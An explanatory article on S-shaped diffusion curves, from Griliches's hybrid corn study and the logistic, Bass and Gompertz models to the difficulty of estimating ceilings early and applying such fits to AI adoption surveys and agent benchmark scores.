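# S-curves of technology diffusion and their use in forecasting AI adoption and AI benchmark scores

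## The logistic curve and its origin in studies of new technologies

An S-curve, or sigmoid, rises slowly, then fast, and then levels off. Economists and sociologists use S-curves to describe diffusion, the spread of a new technology among its potential users. More recently, forecasters have fitted them to the adoption of artificial intelligence (AI) and to AI models' scores on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. The most familiar S-curve is the logistic curve, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst devised in the 1830s to describe population growth. The economist Zvi Griliches made it a standard tool for studying technology in *Hybrid Corn* (1957), where he fitted it to the spread of hybrid corn seed across the United States. The sociologist Everett Rogers made the S-shape familiar to a much wider public in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962).

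### The equation

Let P be the share of a population that uses a technology at time t, and let K be the ceiling, the level at which the curve flattens. The logistic curve follows from one assumption about the speed of growth:

dP/dt = bP(1 − P/K)

The first P makes growth proportional to the use already reached. The term in brackets is the fraction of the ceiling still unfilled, and it acts as a brake. While P is small the bracket is close to 1 and use grows almost exponentially at the rate b; near the ceiling the bracket approaches zero and growth dies away. To solve the equation, move everything in P to one side and split the fraction in two:

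dP/P + dP/(K − P) = b dt

Integrating both sides gives

ln(P / (K − P)) = a + bt

where a is the constant of integration. The expression on the left is the logit. It turns the logistic curve into a straight line with slope b, so that anyone who knows K can estimate a and b by linear regression. Solving for P gives the curve itself:

P(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a+bt))

K is the curve's ceiling. The growth rate, b, sets how fast the curve climbs relative to that ceiling, and a shifts it along the time axis. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, t = −a/b, where P is half of K and is rising by bK/4 per unit of time. The curve is symmetric about that point.

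The growth rate b determines how long the curve takes to climb from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. The logit is −ln 9 at 10% and ln 9 at 90%, a difference of 2 ln 9, or ln 81. Since the logit rises by b each year, the climb takes ln(81)/b years, or about 4.39/b. That is about 4.4 years when b is 1 and 8.8 years when b is 0.5.

### Hybrid corn

Hybrid corn seed, made by crossing inbred lines, yielded about 15 to 20% more than the open-pollinated varieties farmers had planted before. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each growing region. Iowa farmers increased the share of their corn acreage planted with hybrids from 6% in 1935 to 90% in 1940, while farmers in much of the South started about a decade later and switched more slowly. Griliches, then a doctoral student at the University of Chicago, wanted to explain why adoption differed between regions.

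Griliches used the yearly percentage of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed in 31 states and in 132 crop reporting districts, the areas (usually nine to a state) for which the Department of Agriculture compiles figures. The percentages came from mail questionnaires that about 70% of recipients did not answer. State statisticians then adjusted the percentages, and their instructions, in Griliches's paraphrase, were "When in doubt, use a growth curve to adjust the data." These adjustments may therefore explain part of the logistic curve's good fit. Griliches went through the statisticians' correspondence and judged the effect small, since the series still varied a good deal from year to year.

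He chose each ceiling, K, by eye. He plotted an area's percentages on graph paper with a logit scale, tried different values of K, and kept the one that brought the points closest to a straight line. He then dropped the observations below 5% and above 95% of the ceiling, which are liable to very large percentage errors, and fitted a line to the logits of the rest by ordinary least squares. This left between 6 and 16 observations for each state.

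A logistic curve approaches zero without reaching it, so Griliches had to define a starting point. He defined the "origin" as the date when the fitted curve passes 10% of its ceiling, t = (−2.2 − a)/b, with time counted from 1940. He argued that by then seed producers were selling good hybrids in commercial quantities. As a check, he searched published yield trials for the year when hybrids first clearly outyielded the old varieties in each area. The two methods ranked the areas almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.93, and the 10% date was about two years later on average.

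Iowa and Alabama stand near the two ends of his list. The last column below follows from b.

| State | Origin | Growth rate b | Ceiling K | r² | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | −4.34 (about 1936) | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 4.3 |
| Alabama | 7.84 (about 1948) | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 8.6 |

Putting Iowa's three numbers back into the equation gives 5% for 1935 and 90% for 1940, very close to the recorded shares. The r², the fraction of the variation in the logits that the line accounts for, was 0.89 or higher in every state. Griliches advised readers to treat these r² values with caution, because they measure the fit to the logits rather than to the percentages and ignore the extremes he had discarded. Choosing K to make the logits fall close to a straight line also raises r². He called the choice of the logistic "somewhat arbitrary", preferred it to the very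 similar cumulative normal curve because it was simpler to fit, and treated it as a way of summarising data, much like an average, rather than as a law.

He summarised each area's curve by an origin, a growth rate and a ceiling, and explained the differences between areas in all three by profit. The origin depended on the seed producers, who should enter the densest markets first and then move to neighbouring areas, where existing hybrids and sales networks made entry cheaper. Regressions on individual states and districts could not separate the effects of market density and the date of entry in neighbouring areas. When he pooled the districts into 16 groups by year of entry, the two variables accounted for 98% of the variation in origins. That figure overstates how well the theory fits, because grouping areas by the variable to be explained averages away most of the scatter. When he grouped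 them instead by the 12 regions to which particular hybrids were adapted, the two variables still accounted for about 93%, but the coefficient on market density was less than twice its standard error.

The growth rate depended on how much farmers gained by switching. If hybrids add the same percentage to yields everywhere, they add more bushels where yields are already high, and a larger gain is more attractive and quicker to notice. Griliches multiplied the growth rate b by the ceiling K to put all areas on one scale, then regressed the result on corn acres per farm and the yield before hybrids. These two measures accounted for about two-thirds of the variation between states. Between districts, they accounted for 61% in a linear equation and 69% in a logarithmic one. The ceiling also depended on the gain, because where the average gain was small, some farmers stood to lose by switching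 and never would. The same two measures accounted for 71% of the variation in ceilings between states, but between districts the regression accounted for only 39%, even with a measure of farm capital added.

### Ceilings that moved, and the role of time

The estimates for late-adopting states were a weak point. By the fitted values, Alabama reached 90% of its ceiling only around 1956, and North Carolina, with a growth rate of 0.35, would not do so until late 1957, after Griliches had finished his study. He had at most a handful of years of data from the top of the curve, and before growth slows, very different ceilings can fit the data almost equally well. He had noticed signs that southern ceilings were shifting but doubted that the shift mattered for his results.

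Griliches (1960) expanded on this point in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, writing that the ceiling "is not unique or constant" and that better hybrids, a better market for corn or a large change in corn acreage will all move it. In 1959 adoption in the South was still rising, towards a level he now put at roughly 70 to 80% of acreage. His 1957 fits had set the ceiling at 60% in Mississippi and South Carolina and at 53% in Louisiana.

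Changing the estimated ceiling also changes the estimated growth rate. If use rises from 40% to 50% in a year, the logit climbs by 0.92 with a ceiling of 60% but by only 0.41 with a ceiling of 100%, so the implied growth rates differ by a factor of more than two. Longer data series can therefore cast doubt on the explanation of the growth rates as well as on the ceilings. Dixon (1980), in *Hybrid Corn Revisited*, used more recent data and better estimation techniques, compared alternative measures of the rate of diffusion, and reassessed how much of the difference between states profitability could explain. Griliches published a reply in the same journal that year. The exchange drew little attention compared with the original 1957 article. Diamond (2004), in *Zvi Griliches's Contributions to the Economics of Technology and Growth*, counted some 549 citations of that article up to 2002 and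 eight of the reply.

Griliches had a deeper reservation about the logistic curve, which models adoption as a function of time alone. Seed prices, corn prices and the quality of the hybrids enter only through their initial effect on K and b. Looking back, Griliches (1998), in *Introduction to "R&D and Productivity"*, called time in this formulation "essentially exogenous" and admitted that he had not been entirely happy with it. He had tried an alternative in an appendix to his dissertation, modelling the hybrid share in Kansas as a direct function of recent profitability, with a time trend added. The trend alone accounted for about 90% of the variation and profitability for another 1 to 4%. He called the results "uniformly dismal" and blamed his measure of expected profit, since last year's return is a poor guide to what a farmer expects from a new seed. A time trend can fit past data better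 than an economic model, but its forecasts don't account for later changes in prices or quality.

A good logistic fit also doesn't show what caused the spread. The economist Edwin Mansfield, who in 1961 applied the method to twelve innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railways, gave the best-known explanation, word of mouth. If users and non-users meet at random, the chance that a meeting is between a user and a non-user is proportional to P(1 − P), and the logistic equation follows. But in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, David (2003) showed that quite different mechanisms produce the same curve, including competition between firms that reinvest their profits. His own account of the mechanical reaper in the nineteenth-century Midwest did not depend on farmers being unaware of it. A reaper was worth buying only above a certain acreage, so larger farms bought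 first, and smaller ones followed as relative costs shifted and the design improved. The cause matters for forecasting because spread driven by falling costs stalls when costs stop falling, while spread by word of mouth continues as long as people talk.

### Rogers and the individual adopter

Griliches doubted that sociology explained much of the difference between regions. He allowed that schooling or social standing might determine which farmer adopted first, but thought such traits tended to cancel out at the regional level, leaving economic variables as the main influence. Rural sociologists, including Rogers, objected strongly. David thinks Rogers missed the point, since Griliches was explaining differences between whole areas, not individual decisions. However, later evidence on whole areas gives Griliches less support. Skinner and Staiger (2005), in *Technology Adoption From Hybrid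 Corn to Beta Blockers*, found that some states consistently adopted early, whether the technology was hybrid corn, tractors or heart attack drugs. Early adoption was associated with social capital and 1928 high school graduation rates, but not with income per head.

Rogers classified individual adopters by when they adopt. He assumed that adoption dates follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and divided it at whole standard deviations from the mean date. The first 2.5% of adopters are "innovators", the next 13.5% are "early adopters", the next 34% are the "early majority", the next 34% are the "late majority", and the last 16% are "laggards". These percentages follow from the bell curve, so they are the same for any technology. They are also shares of everyone who will eventually adopt, so nobody can say which category a technology has reached without first assuming a ceiling on adoption.

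His list of attributes that affect the speed of adoption is more useful for a forecaster. People adopt an innovation faster when it is clearly better than what they use now, when it fits their habits and values, when they can try it on a small scale, and when others can observe the results. Complexity slows adoption. Hybrid corn was easy to try on a small scale, and Griliches noted that almost no farmer planted the whole corn crop with it the first time. The share of farmers who had tried hybrids was therefore higher than the share of corn acreage planted with them, and the two measures follow separate S-curves.

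Communication is central to Rogers's account of diffusion. Mass media make people aware of an innovation, but he argued that most people decide whether to adopt it after hearing from someone like themselves who already uses it. Adoption accelerates once respected members of a community use it and others can ask them about it.

Adding up Rogers's bell curve over time gives the cumulative normal, an S-curve close to the logistic. The two curves differ in the tails, but over the middle range hardly any data set would be enough to tell them apart. If both take ten years to rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling, the logistic passes 1% about 10.5 years before its midpoint, and the cumulative normal about 9.1 years before.

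### The Bass and Gompertz curves

Word of mouth cannot start from nothing, since the first user has nobody to learn from. Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, dealt with this in 1969 by adding a second source of adoption. With F as the share of eventual adopters who have adopted so far, the Bass model is

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The coefficient p measures outside influence, such as advertising, which acts on everyone who has not yet adopted. The coefficient q measures imitation, which strengthens as the number of users grows. The model reduces to the logistic with growth rate q when p is zero. If q is zero instead, adoption is fastest at launch and slows from then on, so the curve is not S-shaped. When both are positive and q is larger, growth peaks before the halfway mark, at F = 1/2 − p/(2q). The Bass model is the usual choice for first purchases of a new product with a known launch date,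 particularly where publicity brings in many buyers at the start. It requires a count of first-time adopters, which cannot be read from data on repeat sales or total usage.

The Gompertz curve drops the symmetry of the logistic altogether:

P(t) = K · exp(−e^−(a+bt))

The Gompertz curve has its inflection point, where growth is fastest, at 1/e of its ceiling, or about 37%. It approaches the ceiling slowly, taking about 1.6 times as long to go from 50% to 90% as from 10% to 50%. *The Gompertz curve as a growth curve* (Winsor, 1932) recommends it for cases where growth is fastest when roughly 35 to 40% of the total has been realised, but finds no reason to expect it to fit a wider range of cases than other S-curves with three constants. The choice between the Gompertz and logistic curves matters most when the data don't yet show where growth levels off. If growth is fastest at 37% of the true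 ceiling and a forecaster takes that point for the midpoint of a logistic curve, the estimated ceiling will be about a quarter too low.

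## Fitting an S-curve before growth slows

The data Griliches used ran until Iowa's farmers had almost finished switching to hybrid seed, but a forecaster usually has to fit the curve while growth is still speeding up. At that stage the data give a good estimate of the growth rate b but a very poor one of the ceiling K and the inflection point, even when the fitted curve passes close to every observation.

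### Why early data leave the ceiling open

Write the logistic curve with its inflection point, t₀, in place of the constant a:

P(t) = K / (1 + e^(−b(t−t₀)))

Long before the inflection point, the exponential in the denominator is so large that the 1 hardly matters, and the curve is approximately

P(t) ≈ K·e^(−bt₀) · e^(bt)

Early data therefore fix b, the slope of ln P against time, and the product K·e^(−bt₀), but not K and t₀ separately. Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection point later by ln(2)/b leaves the product unchanged. With b = 1 the delay is 0.69, which gives these two curves:

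| t | Ceiling 100, inflection at 0 | Ceiling 200, inflection at 0.69 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.80 | 1.81 | 0.9% |
| −3 | 4.74 | 4.86 | 2.4% |
| −2 | 11.9 | 12.7 | 6.3% |
| 0 | 50 | 67 | 33% |

A measurement error of one unit would hide the gap between the two curves at t = −2, yet one ends up twice as high as the other. Statisticians call K and t₀ weakly identified here because very different values fit the available data almost equally well. Noisy data can even look like exponential growth up to the inflection point. The exponential 51·e^(0.69t) stays within two units of the first curve from t = −5 to t = 0, but at t = 2 the exponential is at 203 and the logistic is at 88.

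*Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) gives the same result in a formal analysis. Estimating a logistic curve's ceiling from early and middle observations produced an extremely wide confidence region, though the ceiling remained identifiable in principle.

### When the early data contain no trace of the limit

If a forecaster knew that a process was exactly logistic, three noise-free readings would be enough, since the curve has three parameters. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, point out that forecasters seldom know this. They write the equation for an S-curve in a more general form:

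dP/dt = b·H(P)·P

H is the damping term, which starts at 1 and falls to zero at the ceiling. In the logistic curve H = 1 − P/K, so growth meets a little resistance from the start, and a fit uses that slight resistance to estimate K. Other processes may meet none until much later. One example is

H(P) = min(1, 2 − 2P/K)

In this model, growth is exponential up to half the ceiling, and the growth rate starts to fall only after that. Curves with ceilings of 1, 2 and 5 are identical until they reach 0.5, so even unlimited noise-free data from before that point can't distinguish them. Fitting a logistic curve to that data still produces an estimate of the ceiling, but the estimate comes from the choice of formula.

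Early adoption figures for a new technology come from the people Rogers called innovators and early adopters, so they are a poor guide to the majority if the majority behaves differently. Sandberg and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated epidemic in two groups, one with 10% of the population and the other with 90%. Two very different combinations of immunity and incubation period produced the same case counts for 18 days, after which the counts diverged sharply.

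In another simulated epidemic, they refitted a logistic curve as cases accumulated. Until the true inflection point, at about t = 20, each new fit put the inflection point near the date of the forecast. A fitted curve with an inflection point near the present is therefore weak evidence that growth is about to slow.

### How much of the curve a fit needs

In *Trying to fit a logistic curve* (December 2025), the mathematician John D. Cook tested curve fitting under favourable conditions. He generated 16 points at random times from a true logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, a growth rate of 1 and an inflection point at 0, then added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. He used a standard fitting program to estimate the ceiling and varied how far along the curve the points extended.

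| Points drawn from t = −5 up to | Share of ceiling reached | Range of fitted ceilings |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | program found no solution |
| 0 | 50% | program found no solution |
| 2 | 88% | 0.8254 to 1.6965 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.9039 to 1.1815 |

The ranges show the extremes over repeated runs, so a typical error is smaller, but the worst estimate was 70% too high even when the data reached 88% of the ceiling. Adding points narrowed the ranges, but the program still found no solution in the cases where it had failed before. A reader of the post ran a Bayesian version with 10,000 observations from the left tail. The result gave a 90% probability that the growth rate was between 0.91 and 1.01, but the ceiling and the inflection point remained poorly determined. In *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, Crozier had run a similar exercise in April 2020 and recovered the right curve only once the data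 began to level off.

In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis reported more optimistic results from about 35,000 simulated fits. Their rule of thumb is that data covering at least half the curve, with errors below 10% on each point, give the ceiling to within 20% with 90% confidence. Cook's failure at the halfway point doesn't necessarily contradict this, because his errors were a fixed 5% of the ceiling. That is nearly three times the height of the curve at t = −4, so his early points contained far less information. Both exercises assume that the underlying curve is logistic, which a forecaster with real data can't take for granted.

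Modis has spent decades fitting logistic curves and defends their use, but he too warns, in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), that a fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows, and that noisier data make this bias worse. He recommends fitting the curve several times with different weights on the observations and keeping the highest reasonable ceiling. Even with this correction, his forecast for American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later.

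### Oil, COVID-19 and solar power

In 1956 the geophysicist M. King Hubbert predicted that American oil production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. His method models cumulative production as an S-curve, so yearly production peaks at the inflection point. American production did peak in 1970, although shale drilling later raised it above that level. World production kept rising. Sandberg and colleagues plot many later forecasts of an imminent world peak, not all of them from fitted curves, that proved wrong. Oil is finite, so a ceiling exists, but the recoverable amount grows as prices rise and drilling technology improves, much as better hybrids raised Griliches's ceilings.

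A peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 used a logistic model and machine learning to forecast COVID-19. It predicted a peak in late October and 14.12 million infections worldwide. By the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote, the infection count was at least ten times as high. Logistic curves had fitted China's outbreaks well, but only in retrospect.

Modis thinks many forecasters fitted S-curves to the wrong quantity. In his section of the survey *Forecasting* (2020), he argues that they should fit cumulative totals for something that will end, such as sales of a single product, and the number per day or per year for something that will persist. He fitted two successive S-curves to daily COVID-19 infections in most of the United States between March and July 2020, and interpreted the plateaus as the level of infection that Americans would tolerate. Daily infections rose far above both plateaus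 the following winter.

Official solar projections made the same kind of error without a fitted S-curve. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the main scenario in the International Energy Agency's (IEA) yearly *World Energy Outlook* held annual installations roughly constant at the current level. Each new edition raised the starting point but kept the flat trend. Constant additions mean that total capacity has stopped accelerating, so each edition in effect put the inflection point at its own publication date. The outlooks of 2002 to 2010 projected additions of 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) for 2015, but the actual figure was 50 GW, according to Unearthed's *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017). Unearthed belongs to Greenpeace, which campaigns on the issue, but academic work supports the general finding. In 2025, Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian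 Breyer of LUT University in Finland reported in the trade journal pv magazine that the outlooks published from 1993 to 2022 had largely underestimated solar growth while getting total energy demand about right. The IEA's scenarios show what follows from stated policies and are not strictly forecasts, though many readers use them that way.

The IEA expects new solar capacity to fall from 634 GW in 2025 to 547 GW in 2026, the first fall in more than a decade (Øvrebø, 2026, *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*). The main cause is a Chinese reform that makes solar producers sell at much lower market prices. The IEA expects growth to resume in 2027 but puts additions in 2030 at only 632 GW, while the research firm BloombergNEF expects 658 GW. The critics' own extrapolation now looks too high, since Lopez, Keiner and Breyer had expected the market to reach 1,000 GW a year between 2025 and 2030.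 No one could have predicted the Chinese reform by fitting a curve to past installations, but someone following Chinese electricity policy might have anticipated it.

### Exponential or S-curve

Because early data provide so little evidence about the ceiling, some forecasters prefer to fit an exponential, which has none. Critics object that an exponential leaves out the known fact that all growth ends, and that readers may plan as if growth will never slow. They think even a rough guess at the limit is better than none. Defenders reply that the exponential is meant only as an approximation within a stated range, and that misplacing the slowdown badly can do more harm than leaving it out.

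An example shows when each side is right. Suppose a technology follows a logistic curve with ceiling 100 and growth rate 1 per year, and now stands at 5. One forecaster assumes exponential growth at the current pace. Another fits a logistic curve that matches the current pace but puts the inflection point at the present, as often happens with early data, and therefore the ceiling at 10.

| | True value | Exponential | Logistic with ceiling 10 |
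|---|---|---|---|
| After one year | 12.5 | 12.9 | 8.7 |
| After four years | 74 | 224 | 10 |

The exponential is 3% too high after one year, and the fitted logistic curve is 30% too low. After four years, neither forecast is useful. More generally, an exponential with the correct early growth rate gives 1/(1 − P/K) times the true logistic value, where P is the true value and K is the ceiling. It is therefore 11% too high when the true curve is at a tenth of its ceiling and 100% too high at half. This makes an exponential reasonable while the forecast stays below about a tenth of the lowest plausible ceiling. Above that, the forecaster needs an explicit assumption about the ceiling.

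In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published in Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, Scott Alexander argues against assuming that a trend will soon slow. Besides solar power, he cites United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates, which repeatedly and wrongly showed the decline easing. He advises modeling the process that drives the trend or, if that isn't possible, assuming that the trend will last about as long again as it already has. If rapid AI progress is dated from 2019, this rule gives a median of seven more years and a 2/(2 + 7), or 22%, chance of an end within two. Dating it from 2017 gives nine years and 18%, and Sandberg and colleagues advise caution with rules of this kind.

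### A case where extrapolation worked

Fitted S-curves can forecast well when the data are plentiful and growth has already slowed. *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance's Seed research group, gives AI agents 134 long tasks in areas such as software engineering, science and formal mathematics, and tracks their best score so far on each. The researchers ran five models for 12 hours per task, three times each, and fitted the average score S with

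S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of time. S_max is its ceiling, t_mid is the time at which it reaches half that ceiling, and β acts as the growth rate. When the curve was fitted to the first 6.5 hours and used to forecast the rest, the typical error (root mean square) was below one point on a 100-point scale for all five models.

Averaging over many tasks made this possible. On a single task, an agent's score may stay flat for hours and then jump when the agent finds a better method. These jumps come at different times on different tasks, so averaging largely smooths them out. If they were fully independent, averaging 134 tasks would cut the random scatter by a factor of √134, or nearly 12. The fit's error did fall steadily as the researchers added tasks. Averaging cannot remove a disturbance that affects every task at once, such as a drop in the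 availability of a model's servers. The researchers suggest that such a drop may partly explain GPT-5.4's larger deviation from its forecast.

The forecast was also easier than those for oil or COVID-19, because after two hours every model had already passed two-thirds of its 12-hour score. The leader, Claude Opus 4.8, rose from 39.0 to 48.1 between hours 2 and 6, but only to 51.3 by hour 12, so a forecast of no change after hour 6 would have missed by 3.2 points. Even the full curves did not show which S-curve was right. Across runs of 12, 28 and 72 hours, four different S-curves had typical errors between 0.390 and 0.404 points, compared with 0.717 for a straight line in log time. The forecast's success is therefore evidence that a smooth average can be extrapolated over a few more hours, but it is little evidence that a ceiling can be found before growth slows.

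### Checking a fit

1. Take the ceiling from outside the series if possible. For a technology, count the people or firms that could use it, under the same definition of use as the data. For an epidemic in a well-mixed population of N people, the simplest estimate is N(1 − 1/R₀), where R₀ is the number of people each case infects, so an R₀ of 2 gives half the population. Knowing the growth rate from similar cases may help too. With five noisy points from before the inflection, Sandberg and colleagues got an average ceiling of 0.88 without the growth rate and 1.04 with it, against a true value of 1. Their starting assumption, any ceiling from 0 to 2 equally likely, was already centred on the right answer, which flatters both results.

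2. Fit several shapes to the same data, including the logistic, the Gompertz and an exponential. If they fit about equally well but lead to different ceilings, the data have not determined the ceiling. The true uncertainty may be wider than the spread between them, since the real process may follow none of these curves.

3. Run held-out tests, which means fitting to the earlier data only and scoring the forecast on the later data. Use a horizon as long as that of the real forecast, and compare the errors with those of simple rules such as no change or constant yearly additions. A test on years when growth had already slowed won't show how the method performs before a slowdown. For that, use the early years of older technologies whose full curves are now known.

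4. Refit at successive dates and write down the inflection point each time. If it keeps moving forward with the date of the fit, the data have not located it. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that damping sets in strongly at the start, in which case it is closer to an upper bound.

5. Report a range, together with the last date to which it applies. Choose a low and a high ceiling that outside knowledge allows, refit the other parameters for each, and give the resulting values for the date that matters. In the worked example at the start, suppose a forecaster has only the first curve's three early readings and can rule out ceilings below 100 but nothing above. With a ceiling of 100 the fit gives 50 at t = 0. An exponential refitted to the same readings, which amounts to having no ceiling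 at all, has a growth rate of about 0.95 and gives about 80. The range to report is therefore 50 to 80, and wider if the readings contain measurement error.

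## Forecasting AI adoption with an S-curve

Griliches used one measure of adoption, the share of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed. Forecasters of AI adoption can choose from many measures, and the US figures for the end of 2025 range from 18% to 78%. Before fitting a curve, they have to decide who counts as a possible adopter and what counts as use, because those decisions affect both the current level of adoption and the highest level it could reach.

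### Who counts, and what counts as use

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a nationally representative sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares the results with two other surveys. The Real-Time Population Survey asks individuals about generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code), and the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty asks senior executives about their firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, adds a figure that weights firms by employment. Ramp, which handles card and bill payments for businesses, tracks how many of its customers pay for AI. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives Ramp's September value.

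| Source | Who counts | What counts as use | Date | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US firms, each counted once | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | December 2025 | 18% |
| Census Bureau | US firms, weighted by employment | the same | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | US workers | generative AI at work | November 2025 | 41% |
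| Survey of Business Uncertainty | US firms, weighted by employment | any AI | November 2025 | 78% |
| Ramp | Ramp's business customers | a payment for AI during the month | September 2026 | 55.9% |

Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but employ only 27% of workers, and large firms use AI more. Weighting by employment therefore raises the Census figure from 18% to 32%, which closes only 14 points of the 60-point gap between 18% and 78%. This is a reason to doubt Allen's view that differences in samples and units are probably the main reason the surveys disagree. Much of the remaining gap may come from how the questions are worded and who answers them. Allen suggests that Census respondents may think only of substantial use, and that executives may feel pressure to report AI use. The 78% figure also counts every employee of a firm that uses AI anywhere, including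 employees who don't use it themselves.

*Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), a post on the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog, interprets Ramp's index as showing that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September 2026. In the same month, only about 24% of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, paid or free. Ramp's customers are probably not typical of American firms. Its index also omits free tools and AI features built into other software, and it includes subscriptions that nobody uses.

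The choice of measure can reverse how regions rank in AI adoption. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* that surveys of workers show more AI use in the United States than in Europe, while surveys of firms show the opposite.

### Which series to fit

Fitting an S-curve requires data that use one definition throughout, but the Census Bureau has changed its question about AI use twice. From September 2023 it asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it changed this to "in any of its business functions", which also covers work such as marketing and accounting. Under the old wording, the adoption rate rose from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. The first reading under the new wording was 17.3%, according to a table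 of the Census results in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied.

Fitting a logistic curve across the change would treat this jump as growth. With a ceiling of 100%, the old series has a growth rate b of about 0.5 a year. A curve drawn from the start of the old series to the first reading of the new one has a b of about 0.8 and reaches half of all firms by late 2027.

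A forecaster who needs the older years can estimate the size of the jump. *Methodology to project Digital Decade trajectories towards 2030* (Torrecillas, Papazoglou and colleagues, 2023) adds a term to the exponent of the logistic curve, which applies from the date of the change. The term shifts the curve in time without changing b or the ceiling. This method assumes that nothing else changed at that date and that use spreads at the same rate under both definitions. A single correction would also suit few industries, since Allen found that the new wording raised reported use by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing.

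*The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) describes how the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in October 2026 to comply with an executive order. The adoption rate was 24.6% in the last survey before this change and 24.2% in the first one after it. The latest reading in Kent Applied's table, for the two weeks ending on 1 November, is 25.0%. The new term has had no obvious effect, but two readings are too few to rule out a small one. It is therefore safest to fit the curve to the 24 readings from mid-November 2025 to early October 2026.

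### What ceiling to assume

At the end of 2025 about 18% of firms used AI, and firms' answers about their plans implied 22% six months later. The 22% is an expectation, not an observation. With time in years, a logistic curve with ceiling K passes through both points if

b = [ln(22/(K − 22)) − ln(18/(K − 18))] / 0.5

A ceiling of 100% gives b = 0.50, and a ceiling of 40% gives b = 0.80.

| Date | Ceiling 100% | Ceiling 40% |
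|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 18% | 18% |
| Mid-2026 | 22% | 22% |
| Early October 2026 | 24.3% | 24.0% |
| End of 2027 | 37% | 32% |
| Early 2029 | 50% | 36% |

In early 2029, the curve with the higher ceiling is still rising by 12.5 points a year, while the other is rising by less than three. The observed 24.6% for early October 2026 is slightly above both curves and does not help to choose between them, because the curves stay less than two points apart until the spring of 2027 and single readings are too noisy. The Census figure, for example, fell by 1.4 points between late January and early February 2026 before recovering.

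Firms' expectation of 22% was close to the late June reading of 21.7%. Highfill and Samuels, in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, compared such expectations with later use from 2023 to 2026. Businesses at first adopted AI more slowly than they had expected, then faster, and lately at about the expected pace. The average error was within two percentage points, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*. Even a one-point error matters here, because if firms had expected 21% instead of 22%, the curve with a ceiling of 100% would reach 50% almost a year later, in late 2029.

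Adoption rates by firm size and industry are more useful for estimating the ceiling. Among firms with at least 250 employees, Willison's average of six Census surveys had reached 40.7% by early October 2026. The Census working paper found rates of 50 to 60% among very large firms in information, professional services and finance. A ceiling of 40% for all firms is still possible, because 57% of firms have fewer than five employees and only about 23% of these use AI. If adoption levelled off at 25% among these very small firms and 60% among all larger firms, the overall rate would be 40%. Forecasters who assume a 40% ceiling are therefore making an assumption about very small firms, which they can check against those firms' adoption rates.

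Executives expect little further spread of AI across firms. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) reports that, in surveys from seven countries between May and July 2026, only 4% of firms on net expected to start using AI within three years. Highfill and Samuels tested a horizon of six months.

### Reports of a plateau

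*New Data Reveals AI Adoption In Corporate Spaces Leveling Off* (Mousicos, 2025) reported in June 2025 that Ramp's index had flattened at 41% in May after ten months of growth. The pause lasted about two months. The index was at 41.3% in June, and Ramp's *Business AI adoption grew 2% in July* (2025) put it at 43.3% in July. It reached 44.8% in October (Ramp, *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*, 2025) and 50.6% in April 2026 (VentureBeat, *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption*, 2026).

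The share of Ramp's customers paying OpenAI fell from 35.8% in October 2025 to 32.3% in April 2026, while the share paying Anthropic rose from 14.3% to 34.4%. A curve fitted only to OpenAI, the leading supplier in October, would have shown a plateau that AI adoption as a whole had not reached.

Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, published a similar warning in September 2025. Its chart of Census data showed AI use at large firms falling from about 14% to 12%. The survey adopted a broader question two months later, so the warning can't be checked directly, but Willison found that under the new wording AI use at large firms rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October.

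Ramp's index has since been flat again, at 56% in July 2026, according to TechInformed, and 55.9% in September. The Census figure rose from 21.8% to 24.6% over roughly the same period, from late July to early October. Earlier Ramp values are not strictly comparable with the July and September values because Ramp revised its method in June 2026, as it explained in *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026). OpenAI's share was 32.3% under the old method and 39.5% in the next monthly release, although Ramp described the share as essentially flat.

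### Published forecasts

Few researchers have fitted formal diffusion models to AI. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) lists a handful of examples, including a Bass model of AI patents and an epidemic-style model of more than 380,000 firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland.

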